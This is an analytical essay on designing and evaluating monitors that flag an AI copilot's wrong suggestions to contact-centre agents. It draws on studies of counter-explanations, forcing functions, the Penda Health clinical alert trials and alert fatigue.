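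The researchers then added counter-explanations, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. Some people saw these every time, and others saw them only after a trust rating above 8. In moments of high trust, the timed version reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. It reduced both kinds of mistake combined by 19% to 36%, so people weren't simply rejecting everything. Counter-explanations that appeared every time helped less, and with an overconfident AI they left trusting users worse off than no counter-explanation. Each condition had only 20 or 30 participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

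A contact centre can't ask agents to rate their trust after every suggestion, and Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't estimate trust reliably from people's behaviour. A monitor can instead show a reason for doubt only when it flags a suggestion as risky. Nobody tested this timing in these experiments, but constant counter-explanations worked less well, which is a good argument against attaching a reason for doubt to every suggestion.

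Agents could also look at the source and judge for themselves. Warren and colleagues put two evidence documents inside the task window, where people could open them with a click. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier research that they cite, people clicked links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The tasks differed, and Warren's participants had plenty of time, but an agent is surely more likely to read a line on the screen than to open an article in another tab. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors the documents prevented.

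The flag has to show the right source, which in the refund call is the line from the policy table, not the outdated article behind the suggestion. That line can give the agent both a reason for doubt and a source in a dozen words. The flag should also include the date of the change and the team responsible for the policy, because the table can be wrong too. Some of Warren's participants trusted evidence simply because it contained statistics, even though they didn't know where it came from.

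### A passive mark or a required step

An agent can overlook a coloured mark beside a suggestion, whereas a required step makes them act before they can continue. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function when it is meant to make people think before accepting an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) applied it to AI advice. One version asks people to make their own decision before they see the AI's.

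These steps reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating. Asking agents to write their own answer before seeing each suggestion would also use up the time the copilot saves.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested shorter steps with a language model. They asked 214 people to review the model's plans and drafts for writing tasks, such as a summary of product reviews. Before seeing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

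The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and they didn't increase mental effort. Combining the two steps brought no further benefit and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chooses a flag based on agents' preferences could pick the less effective one.

A question about assumptions suits the refund call because the suggestion assumes that the old limit still applies. The flag could show the question "Did the customer buy this within the last 30 days?" The agent has to look at the purchase date to answer it. An agent in a hurry can tick a box labelled "I have checked this answer" without reading anything.

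A forced pause is simpler to build. Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer to a science question whenever their trust was above 8. The pause gave people time to consider the AI's answer, which reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their final answers. When trust was low, showing "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before the answer did not help.

On a call, however, 10 seconds of silence is a long time. If the flag gives the agent nothing to check, the delay only makes the customer wait longer. Requiring the agent to answer a question is a better use of the time, but only flags in the top severity tier should do this.

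### When an unflagged suggestion looks verified

Flags may also change how agents treat unflagged suggestions, because when some items carry warnings, people may assume that the rest have passed a check. Pennycook and colleagues found this in a study of labels on misinformation and called it the implied truth effect.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 1,354 people, who rated news posts with true or false claims. Some posts had photographs made by people and others had images made by AI. Labelling the AI images reduced belief in the false claims shown with them. But it also increased belief in false claims shown with human-made images, which had no label, and reduced belief in true claims shown with labelled images.

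These labels described how an image was made, but participants seem to have used them as a shortcut for judging whether the claim was true. A monitor's flag is directly about whether a suggestion is wrong, so agents would have even more reason to take a missing flag as a sign that the suggestion is right. The effect could still be smaller in a contact centre, because agents can check a suggestion against the customer's record and their own experience.

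The strict monitor from the previous section flags 180 of the 300 wrong suggestions in a day and misses 120. Suppose agents catch 76% of wrong suggestions when they see no flag, as in the example audit, and 88% when they see one. Without the monitor, 72 errors a day reach customers. With it, about 22 flagged errors and 29 unflagged ones get through, a total of about 50. But if agents start to check unflagged suggestions less carefully and catch only 58% of the errors among them, the total returns to 72, the same as without the monitor.

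The best protection is probably to show no sign of approval on unflagged suggestions. They should look the same as they did before the company installed the monitor, with no tick or "verified" badge. The results for split advice support this, since visible agreement made people less likely to catch errors.

Agents should also know what the monitor can miss. Training could include real examples of unflagged errors and a statement such as "This monitor misses about four in ten wrong suggestions." Lim and colleagues similarly told users that their fallacy detector was 84% accurate on average, though they didn't test whether the disclosure changed anyone's behaviour. If a check runs out of time on a consequential suggestion, the screen should read "Not checked" so that the agent doesn't mistake a missing result for a good one.

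There is no strong evidence that any of these measures works for copilots. The company should therefore compare the pass-through rate for unflagged suggestions with the rate for similar suggestions before it introduced flags. If the rate has risen, agents may be relying on the monitor to catch errors that it misses.

### Three flags for the refund call

It is Wednesday 7 October, and the customer bought her item 45 days ago. The copilot suggests: "You're within our 60-day refund period, so you qualify for a full refund." A vague flag might read:

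> This answer may be inaccurate. Please check before replying.

The agent can read this in two or three seconds, but then has to guess what to check. They may reread the suggestion and find nothing odd. Searching the knowledge base would only confirm the 60-day limit, so the flag could make the customer wait longer and leave the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

A specific flag highlights "60 days" in the suggestion and adds a dated policy line:

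> Refund limit: 30 days since Monday 5 October (was 60). This customer bought 45 days ago.

This takes perhaps four or five seconds to read. The agent can compare 45 with 30 without leaving the screen and see why the copilot got it wrong. If the purchase date is incorrect or a manager has approved an exception, the agent knows enough to overrule the flag. This design seems the best of the three for most suggestions that deserve a flag.

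The third flag requires an answer before the agent can send the message or start the return:

> The refund limit has been 30 days since Monday 5 October. The customer bought this item 45 days ago. Choose one: outside the limit / manager approved an exception / purchase date is wrong.

Reading this flag and choosing an answer might take about 10 seconds, or longer if the agent has to look for an exception. That delay is reasonable when the next click would pay out money. The answers also give the company a record of possible false alarms. On a phone call, though, the agent could read the suggestion aloud and promise a payment before the software blocks it, so the policy line has to come before the question.

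If the company blocks the suggestion instead, agents can use the third flag's options to request an exception. A useful replacement for the 60-day answer might be "Refunds are available for 30 days after purchase, so this order is outside the limit." The company should write this sentence in advance and fill in the number from the policy table, because the copilot might use the old article again if it rewrote the answer.

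### What the agent can say while checking

An agent with a customer waiting also needs something to say. Without it, the easiest way to fill the silence is to read out the suggestion. A short holding line can go beneath the flag:

> "Let me check the refund terms for your purchase date before I confirm that."

This line is true and explains the pause without promising anything. "That should be fine, let me just check" is worse, because the customer may hear it as a yes. "The computer has flagged your request" could make her think the company suspects her of something. In a chat, the agent can send the holding line with one click. On a call, agents will sound more natural if they learn a few such lines in training and put them in their own words.

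Sometimes the flag will arrive after the agent has begun to read the suggestion aloud. The agent then needs a correction:

> "I'm sorry, I need to correct what I just told you. The refund limit is now 30 days. I'll ask whether we can make an exception for you."

The last sentence belongs there only if the company makes exceptions. The agent should make the correction before the call ends, while the customer can still ask questions and before she acts on the promise. If she has already relied on it, for instance by buying a replacement, the agent should pass the case to a manager who can decide whether to honour the refund.

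## Whether flags reduce errors in live work

No published controlled trial appears to have tested flags on a copilot's suggestions in a contact centre. The closest live evidence comes from clinics in Nairobi, where a language model checked clinicians' notes during visits and warned them about possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed the notes found fewer errors among clinicians who saw the warnings, but a later randomised trial found no clear improvement in patients' health.

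### Why handling time doesn't answer the question

Existing contact-centre trials mostly compare agents with and without a copilot. Ni and colleagues did this at Alibaba, and the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes a year-long experiment on AI-generated replies with 138 agents and over 250,000 conversations. Both studies tested the suggestions rather than warnings about them.

A flag that works should make some conversations longer, because the agent stops to check. In the refund call, an agent who relays the 60-day answer finishes sooner than one who reads the policy line. Vendors often report that their tools shorten handling time, but a manager who looked only at that measure would count the agent's mistake as an improvement.

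*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment at Alibaba, in which chats handled by AI alone were faster but rated lower. The experiment included 647 agents in August 2024, of whom 302 supervised an AI system that talked to customers directly about standard issues. The system finished 35% of its chats without human help. These chats were 64.6% shorter than similar ones that people handled. Customers came back about the same issue just as often, but rated the chats 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale.

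In the other chats, an agent took over, either because a monitoring algorithm triggered the handover or because the agent stepped in unprompted. The table compares these chats with similar ones that agents handled from the start.

| Reason for the handover | Chat length | Repeat contacts | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm found a problem the AI couldn't solve | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
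| Algorithm detected a frustrated customer | 40.8% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Agent stepped in unprompted | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points, possibly by chance | Down 0.52 |

Wang and colleagues argue that the algorithm detected frustration too late. The handovers it triggered came later in the chat than the others, and the agents then sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. This seems plausible, but Alibaba randomised which agents supervised the AI system, not which chats triggered a warning, so the experiment can't show how the same chats would have gone without the algorithm. The comparison chats presumably included many customers who never became frustrated, so some of the difference would remain even if every warning came early.

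### AI Consult at Penda Health

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. The study took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship.

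When the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green shows a tick, and yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red shows a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change their decision.

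Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. Some left before the rollout, so 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The software also ran its checks on the comparison group's notes but hid the results, which let the researchers count the alerts those clinicians would have seen.

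To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool.

| | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
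| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could be due to chance. The later reductions amount to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

Between the two periods, Penda changed how it managed the tool. It had been tracking the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At the start, this share was between 35% and 40% both in the group that could see the alerts and in the group that could not, so showing them to clinicians had changed very little.

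Some of the causes were practical. AI Consult had become slow when many clinicians used it at once, so Penda's engineers rebuilt part of the software. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, too late for an alert to help. Penda coached them to write the notes during the visit. It also appointed a champion in each clinic to help colleagues use the tool, and showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

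Korom and colleagues see this as evidence that a tool needs active management to work. That is reasonable, but the coaching makes the effect of the alerts harder to isolate. The comparison group received neither alerts nor coaching, and coaching alone might have prevented some errors. Not everyone responded to the coaching, either. Among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate of unresolved alerts rose again towards the end of the study.

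Clinicians also triggered fewer alerts over time. The share of visits in which at least one part of the notes was flagged red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% with AI Consult, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes, but they may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. A longer note often reflects a more careful examination, but the extra detail could also prevent an alert without changing the patient's treatment.

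The extra checking lengthened the median visit by about a quarter, from 13.0 minutes without AI Consult to 16.4 with it. Contact centres usually track handling time, and by that measure the tool would have looked like a failure.

Treatment errors were common even after a green result. The physicians found them in 34% of visits where the last treatment check was green, compared with 54% for yellow and 68% for red. Penda had added the green tick so that clinicians wouldn't wait in case an alert was coming.

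### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Physicians then judged the reported events from summaries that didn't identify the clinician's group.

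Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range was 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results may point in different directions because patients in the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other group. Neither result is good evidence that the tool helped or harmed patients.

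Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The results make an effect that large unlikely, but the true effect could be anywhere from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers call any benefit "probably modest", which is fair in absolute terms, but their central estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 would be a reduction of about a quarter.

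The notes improved with AI Consult. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher. But the researchers found no clear difference in specific decisions such as whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly, diagnosed high blood pressure or recognised malnutrition in children. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

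### What harm the alerts did

Neither study linked a serious injury to AI Consult's advice. The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths across the two groups, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

During the 2025 study, Penda staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult. In three of the seven, the tool had given guidance that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed it. One patient was an infant who died after arriving with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels. The model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At that stage the software didn't display red alerts reliably, and it isn't clear whether the clinician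 saw them.

Clinicians in the later trial also did not always follow good advice fully. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified only 28.4% of the time.

Results were less reassuring for an older version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open themselves. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024. The tool had given actively harmful advice in 115 of these visits, and the advice appeared in the clinician's final notes in 67 of them (58%). In another 118 visits, the tool helped the clinician remove a risk from their original notes. The tool therefore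 removed more risks than it added, but the added risks were still substantial.

Penda's quality team had earlier audited 99 outputs from this version and found none harmful. At the 7.8% rate found in the later review, we would expect about eight. The later reviewers may have used a stricter standard, or the tool's performance may have changed between the two reviews. Either way, a contact centre shouldn't rely only on the team that runs its monitor to judge whether the flags are good.

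### Why fewer errors in the notes may not improve outcomes

The two Penda studies are less contradictory than they look. The figures in the 2025 study imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult. Only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure, so most such errors can't have caused one. Many primary care patients recover even if their treatment isn't ideal.

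If AI Consult reduced treatment failures by the same 12.7% as treatment errors, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.5. Using the trial's allowance for differences between clinicians, a study would need roughly 140,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, but the trial had fewer than 10,000.

A tool can therefore help some patients without measurably changing the average. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician named Njeri says AI Consult prompted her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Her account is believable, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how often an alert misleads a clinician.

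Alternatively, AI Consult may have improved the notes more than the care. The raters in the 2025 study never met the patients. If a clinician examined a patient but didn't write it down, an alert could raise the score by prompting the clinician to record the examination, without changing the patient's care.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this more directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). For each patient, a community health worker wrote a care plan, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient, decided on the actual treatment and compared the worker's two plans without being told which was which. The worker's plans did not affect the patient's care.

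After getting the feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians, however, found something wrong with 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out necessary medicines slightly less often, but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

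Academic physicians then reviewed the written notes for 59 of the patients. They judged that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined the same patients reported a reduction of only 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge that the academics had more training and may have recognised benefits that the other physicians missed, particularly for patients with high blood pressure. The researchers had also chosen these cases because the plans seemed especially harmful or had changed a lot. Still, this is good evidence that a review of written notes can make a tool look more useful than it does to someone who has seen the patient.

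The health workers were also poor at filtering the advice. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's decisions as towards them. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. They may have taken less care than usual because they knew their plans wouldn't affect treatment.

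Patients' reports can also mislead. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicine later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicine. Some patients may have wanted a medicine they didn't need and left satisfied, like a customer who gets a refund they weren't owed.

A contact centre should therefore judge flags by what agents told customers and which actions they took, rather than by agents' case notes or customers' ratings. It can check this more easily than a clinic can, because a recording and a payment record can usually show whether the error reached the customer.

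### Objections to the 2025 study

One objection is that clinicians made so many errors that almost any check would have caught some. The study's figures imply diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without AI Consult, as well as the treatment errors in 57%. Korom and colleagues attribute high error rates to the conditions of Kenyan primary care, where clinicians see many patients with a wide range of illnesses and have few diagnostic tests. Agweyu and colleagues, by contrast, think Penda's regular audits and feedback had already raised standards, which left AI Consult less room to improve care than it might have had elsewhere. Both could be right, since Penda may be better than other clinics nearby and still make many mistakes.

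The measure of error is also unreliable, because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement scores were between 0.22 and 0.29, much closer to chance than to perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one. If the physicians shared a preference for longer notes, that would be a bigger problem, because it would favour the clinicians with AI Consult.

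Korom and colleagues respond that they trained the raters, gave them worked examples and didn't tell them which clinicians had used the tool. They also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. The models' ratings agreed with the physicians' slightly more than the physicians' agreed with each other, and generally showed larger benefits. But the researchers concede that this may be because a language model had also assessed the notes while clinicians were writing them. These ratings therefore don't rule out a bias towards notes that look good to a language model.

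OpenAI's involvement is another concern, because the company had an obvious interest in a positive result. It funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis, and several of the authors work there, all of which the paper discloses. The later trial is more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, although the company gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda. The trial also found better-rated notes, so OpenAI's influence probably isn't the main explanation for that result. However, the trial can't show whether the notes reflect better care.

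### How much carries over to a contact centre

Switching on alerts may do very little by itself, which seems to be the lesson that transfers best to customer service. Penda's clinicians mostly left their decisions unchanged until the alerts arrived quickly and managers followed up on ignored ones. The trial introduced no extra incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason the tool's effect on patients was unclear. A contact centre that installs a monitor and leaves agents to get used to it could easily see no benefit, even if the flags are accurate.

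The size of the effect is much harder to transfer to customer service. AI Consult checks a decision the clinician has already made, while a copilot monitor checks another AI system's advice. Agents may find a flag easier to accept because it doesn't imply that they made a mistake. But when an alert is wrong, a clinician can return to their own diagnosis. An agent often has no answer yet, so a false alarm may take longer to resolve or lead to a wrongful rejection.

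Agents also can't learn to trigger fewer flags the way Penda's clinicians did, because the copilot writes the suggestions. But they can learn which suggestions tend to be wrong. After a few flags about the new refund limit, an agent may check the purchase date without being reminded. That would help with recurring errors, but not with one-off errors such as a delivery date taken from the wrong order.

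Agents also have less time than the clinicians in the trial, whose median consultation took 11 minutes. The chats that Wang and colleagues studied averaged less than eight minutes, and agents handled about three at once. If flags made every chat a quarter longer, as AI Consult did with visits in 2025, few contact centres would keep them. Flags would have to appear on a small share of suggestions and take only seconds to resolve.

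Clinicians usually have more training than agents and more reason to worry about a mistake, but after weeks of coaching they still left red alerts unresolved in a fifth of visits. Agents may well ignore a larger share, especially when an error would cause a minor inconvenience. But many of the flags agents see should be easier to check, because comparing 45 days with a 30-day limit takes much less expertise than reconsidering a diagnosis.

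The biggest difference may be how often errors occur. Treatment errors were so common at Penda that even a mediocre check would often be right. The physicians found treatment errors in about 53% of all visits and 68% of those that ended with a red treatment alert. The odds of an error were therefore only about 1.9 times as high in visits with a red alert as in visits overall. If 3% of a copilot's suggestions were wrong and a monitor's flags were no more informative than these alerts, only about 6% of the flags would be correct.

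This is somewhat unfair to AI Consult, because clinicians had already fixed some of the problems it found and the physicians' ratings were unreliable. But it shows why a contact centre can't expect Penda's results from a monitor that only asks a general-purpose model whether something looks wrong.

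## Whether repeated flags cause alert fatigue

The term "alert fatigue" covers several reasons agents ignore flags, each with a different remedy. An agent may have learned that only 6% of flags are right, which is a sensible reason to ignore them. Other agents may no longer notice the flags or have no time to read them. Studies of clinicians show that they often respond less as alerts accumulate. The studies suggest that this is due more to the number and usefulness of the alerts than to repetition itself, though few of the studies can separate these causes.

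### Three explanations for a falling response

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. An agent who has seen the same yellow warning box thirty times this week may stop noticing it, whether or not the earlier flags were correct. If habituation is the problem, agents will miss both correct and false flags, and a break or a change of colour should restore some of their attention.

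Agents learn reasonable disregard from experience. About five in six of the loose monitor's flags fall on correct suggestions, so an agent who dismisses them all is usually right. If reasonable disregard is the problem, agents will ignore some types of flag much more than others, and changing the flags' colour won't help for long. Agents should pay more attention again only once the flags become more accurate and they have had time to notice.

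Agents have to answer for handling time, but the company pays for missed errors, so skipping a check can be reasonable for the agent and still bad for the company. If one flag in six is right and a missed error costs $60, a check that costs ten cents is well worth making.

An overloaded agent would read the flag if there were time. If overload is the problem, agents should respond less to flags when they have three chats open or several flags on the screen, and respond normally again as soon as the workload eases.

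| Change | Habituation | Reasonable disregard | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags look different but are no more accurate | Response recovers for a while | Little change | Little change |
| Flags become more accurate but no rarer | Little change | Response recovers gradually | Little change |
| Agents handle fewer chats at once | Little change | Little change | Response recovers quickly |

To look for these patterns, a contact centre needs to know which flags were true, what type each was, how many chats the agent had open and how many flags the agent had seen in recent weeks. Overload is the easiest to identify, because managers can compare the same agents in busy and quiet hours. Habituation and disregard are harder to separate, because an agent who has seen more flags has usually seen more false ones too. To tell them apart, the centre has to change either how the flags look or how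 accurate they are, and keep the other the same.

Comparing people with different amounts of exposure in the same week also helps. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a "habituation effect" as the difference between people who have had an algorithm's advice all along and people who are receiving it for the first time. Their term is broader than the one used here because it includes anything people learn from exposure, such as well-founded distrust. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with this kind of change in behaviour.

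### Evidence from clinical alerts

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested whether overload or habituation, which the paper calls desensitisation, better explains alert fatigue. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Their software showed them almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and over 300,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

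Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Those who received more than about three per visit accepted 16% of them, while the rest accepted 27%. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference, so a heavy overall workload doesn't seem to have caused the lower acceptance.

Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Ancker and colleagues couldn't check over a million alerts by hand, so they used these repeats as a rough measure of how many were uninformative. On this reading, the result supports the idea that clinicians reasonably ignored uninformative reminders as much as the idea that they were overloaded.

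The researchers found little sign of habituation. They followed six new reminders from launch, and only one started with a high response that then declined. It was a flu vaccination reminder, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and the typical clinician was already receiving over 4,000 a year. Some clinicians may have stopped noticing reminders long before the new ones arrived.

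It is also uncertain whether frequent reminders cause clinicians to ignore them or the reverse. A reminder that a clinician ignores may well come back at the next visit, which would raise the count. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it.

Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, come closer to separating the effect of a crowded screen from that of accumulated exposure. They followed a single alert at UCLA Health that appeared, without interrupting the doctor, when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. Over 41 months it appeared in 55,649 visits to 418 physicians.

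At first, doctors responded to 50% to 60% of the depression alerts. In June 2019, the average number of other reminders in the same visit rose from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then declined gradually over many months. If the extra reminders had only crowded the screen, we would expect a sudden drop.

The total number of reminders a doctor had seen in the previous 90 days mattered more than the number in the current visit. Doctors in the highest quarter, with more than 720 reminders, had 62% lower odds of responding than those in the lowest quarter, with fewer than 125. Three or more competing reminders in the same visit lowered the odds by only 22%. The count doesn't show how many reminders were useful, so the decline could be because doctors got used to the reminders or because they learned to distrust them. The doctors were still reading at least some reminders, because they responded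 more often when the patient's depression score was higher.

Response rates can also decline when alerts are rare. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) studied alerts that asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial. According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, the response rate started at about 50% and was between 30% and 40% after 36 weeks. The 178 doctors received 907 alerts, or about five each, which seems too few for them to have stopped noticing the alerts. Perhaps they lost interest in the trial or had already considered the most suitable patients.

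Other alerts keep their effect for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 60% of these warnings in 2020, 66% in 2022 and 60% in 2024. They were also highly selective, accepting 40% of the warnings about patients with a record of earlier use of such drugs and, judging by the published counts, about 96% of the rest. There were only about 600 warnings in 2024, so this is much better evidence about rare, specific flags than about frequent ones.

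### When ignoring an alert is the right decision

Reviews of drug warnings report that clinicians override a very high share of them, going ahead with the order anyway. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, pooled studies of drug interaction warnings and estimated an override rate of 80%. An earlier review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the rate at 90%.

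These override rates include justified overrides, so they don't show how often clinicians were wrong. A doctor may override an allergy warning, for example, because the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, many of which had pharmacists or physicians judge whether overrides were appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

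In one outpatient study, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 60% of drug interaction warnings. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the interaction overrides. By that standard, clinicians wrongly overrode about 53% of all interaction warnings and 6% of all allergy warnings, even though they overrode allergy warnings more often.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) argues that differences like these are a reason to doubt fatigue as the explanation. Tired clinicians would probably override every type of alert at a similar rate. These clinicians may instead have misjudged how serious the interactions were, in which case a clearer explanation would help more than fewer warnings. A contact centre should check whether agents dismiss true flags of every type or mainly those that are hard to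 understand.

Most alerts in some systems are uninformative. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers considered only 28 of 382 medication alerts clinically relevant, although the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Doctors did not override 182 of the alerts, and at least 154 of those must have been irrelevant by the reviewers' standard. A low override rate therefore isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment.

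One doctor quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because they were too poor to rely on. A customer service agent who considers a monitor's flags unreliable may likewise miss one about a new refund limit without being fatigued.

### What happens with security warnings

Security analysts, who watch company networks for attacks, face a similar problem. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research by Alahmadi and colleagues, among others, which found that analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alert that harmless local activity explains. For instance, a nightly backup might look like someone copying the company's files, and an analyst who has investigated that alert a few times has good reason to start ignoring it.

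Ignoring an alert that is usually wrong is reasonable, but it becomes dangerous when a real attack triggers the same alert. In a contact centre, for example, a monitor might often flag valid refunds because managers' exceptions are missing from the customer record. Agents would learn that a refund flag usually means a missing exception. If the refund limit then changed and the monitor correctly flagged refunds above it, agents would dismiss those flags too.

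The evidence for habituation is better for security warnings that people see on their own devices. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) measured brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to repeated warnings fell during each day and partly recovered between days. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. In a separate three-week field experiment, people heeded warnings about the permissions requested by phone apps less often over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings varied in appearance.

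Ancker and colleagues found little sign of habituation, but it is real. Changing a warning's appearance improves people's response to it without making it more accurate, which is hard to explain if they were deliberately ignoring it. However, the participants weren't serving customers, and customer service agents have more opportunity to learn which flags matter. Habituation may therefore account for a smaller part of the decline in response to flags in a contact centre.

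### Compliance and reliance

A monitor affects agents both when it raises a flag and when it doesn't. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguished compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (relaxing when there is none). An agent complies by checking a flagged suggestion and relies on the monitor by sending an unflagged one without checking it.

The simplest theory is that false alarms reduce compliance and missed errors reduce reliance. Agents would then learn to ignore the loose monitor's flags. With the strict monitor, they would learn to keep checking unflagged suggestions, if they ever learned about the errors it missed. But the two effects aren't fully separate. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) reports an experiment in which false alarms reduced both. People who distrusted the alarm also paid more attention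 to the underlying information when it was silent. An agent who did this would catch a few more unflagged errors but lose much of the time the monitor was supposed to save.

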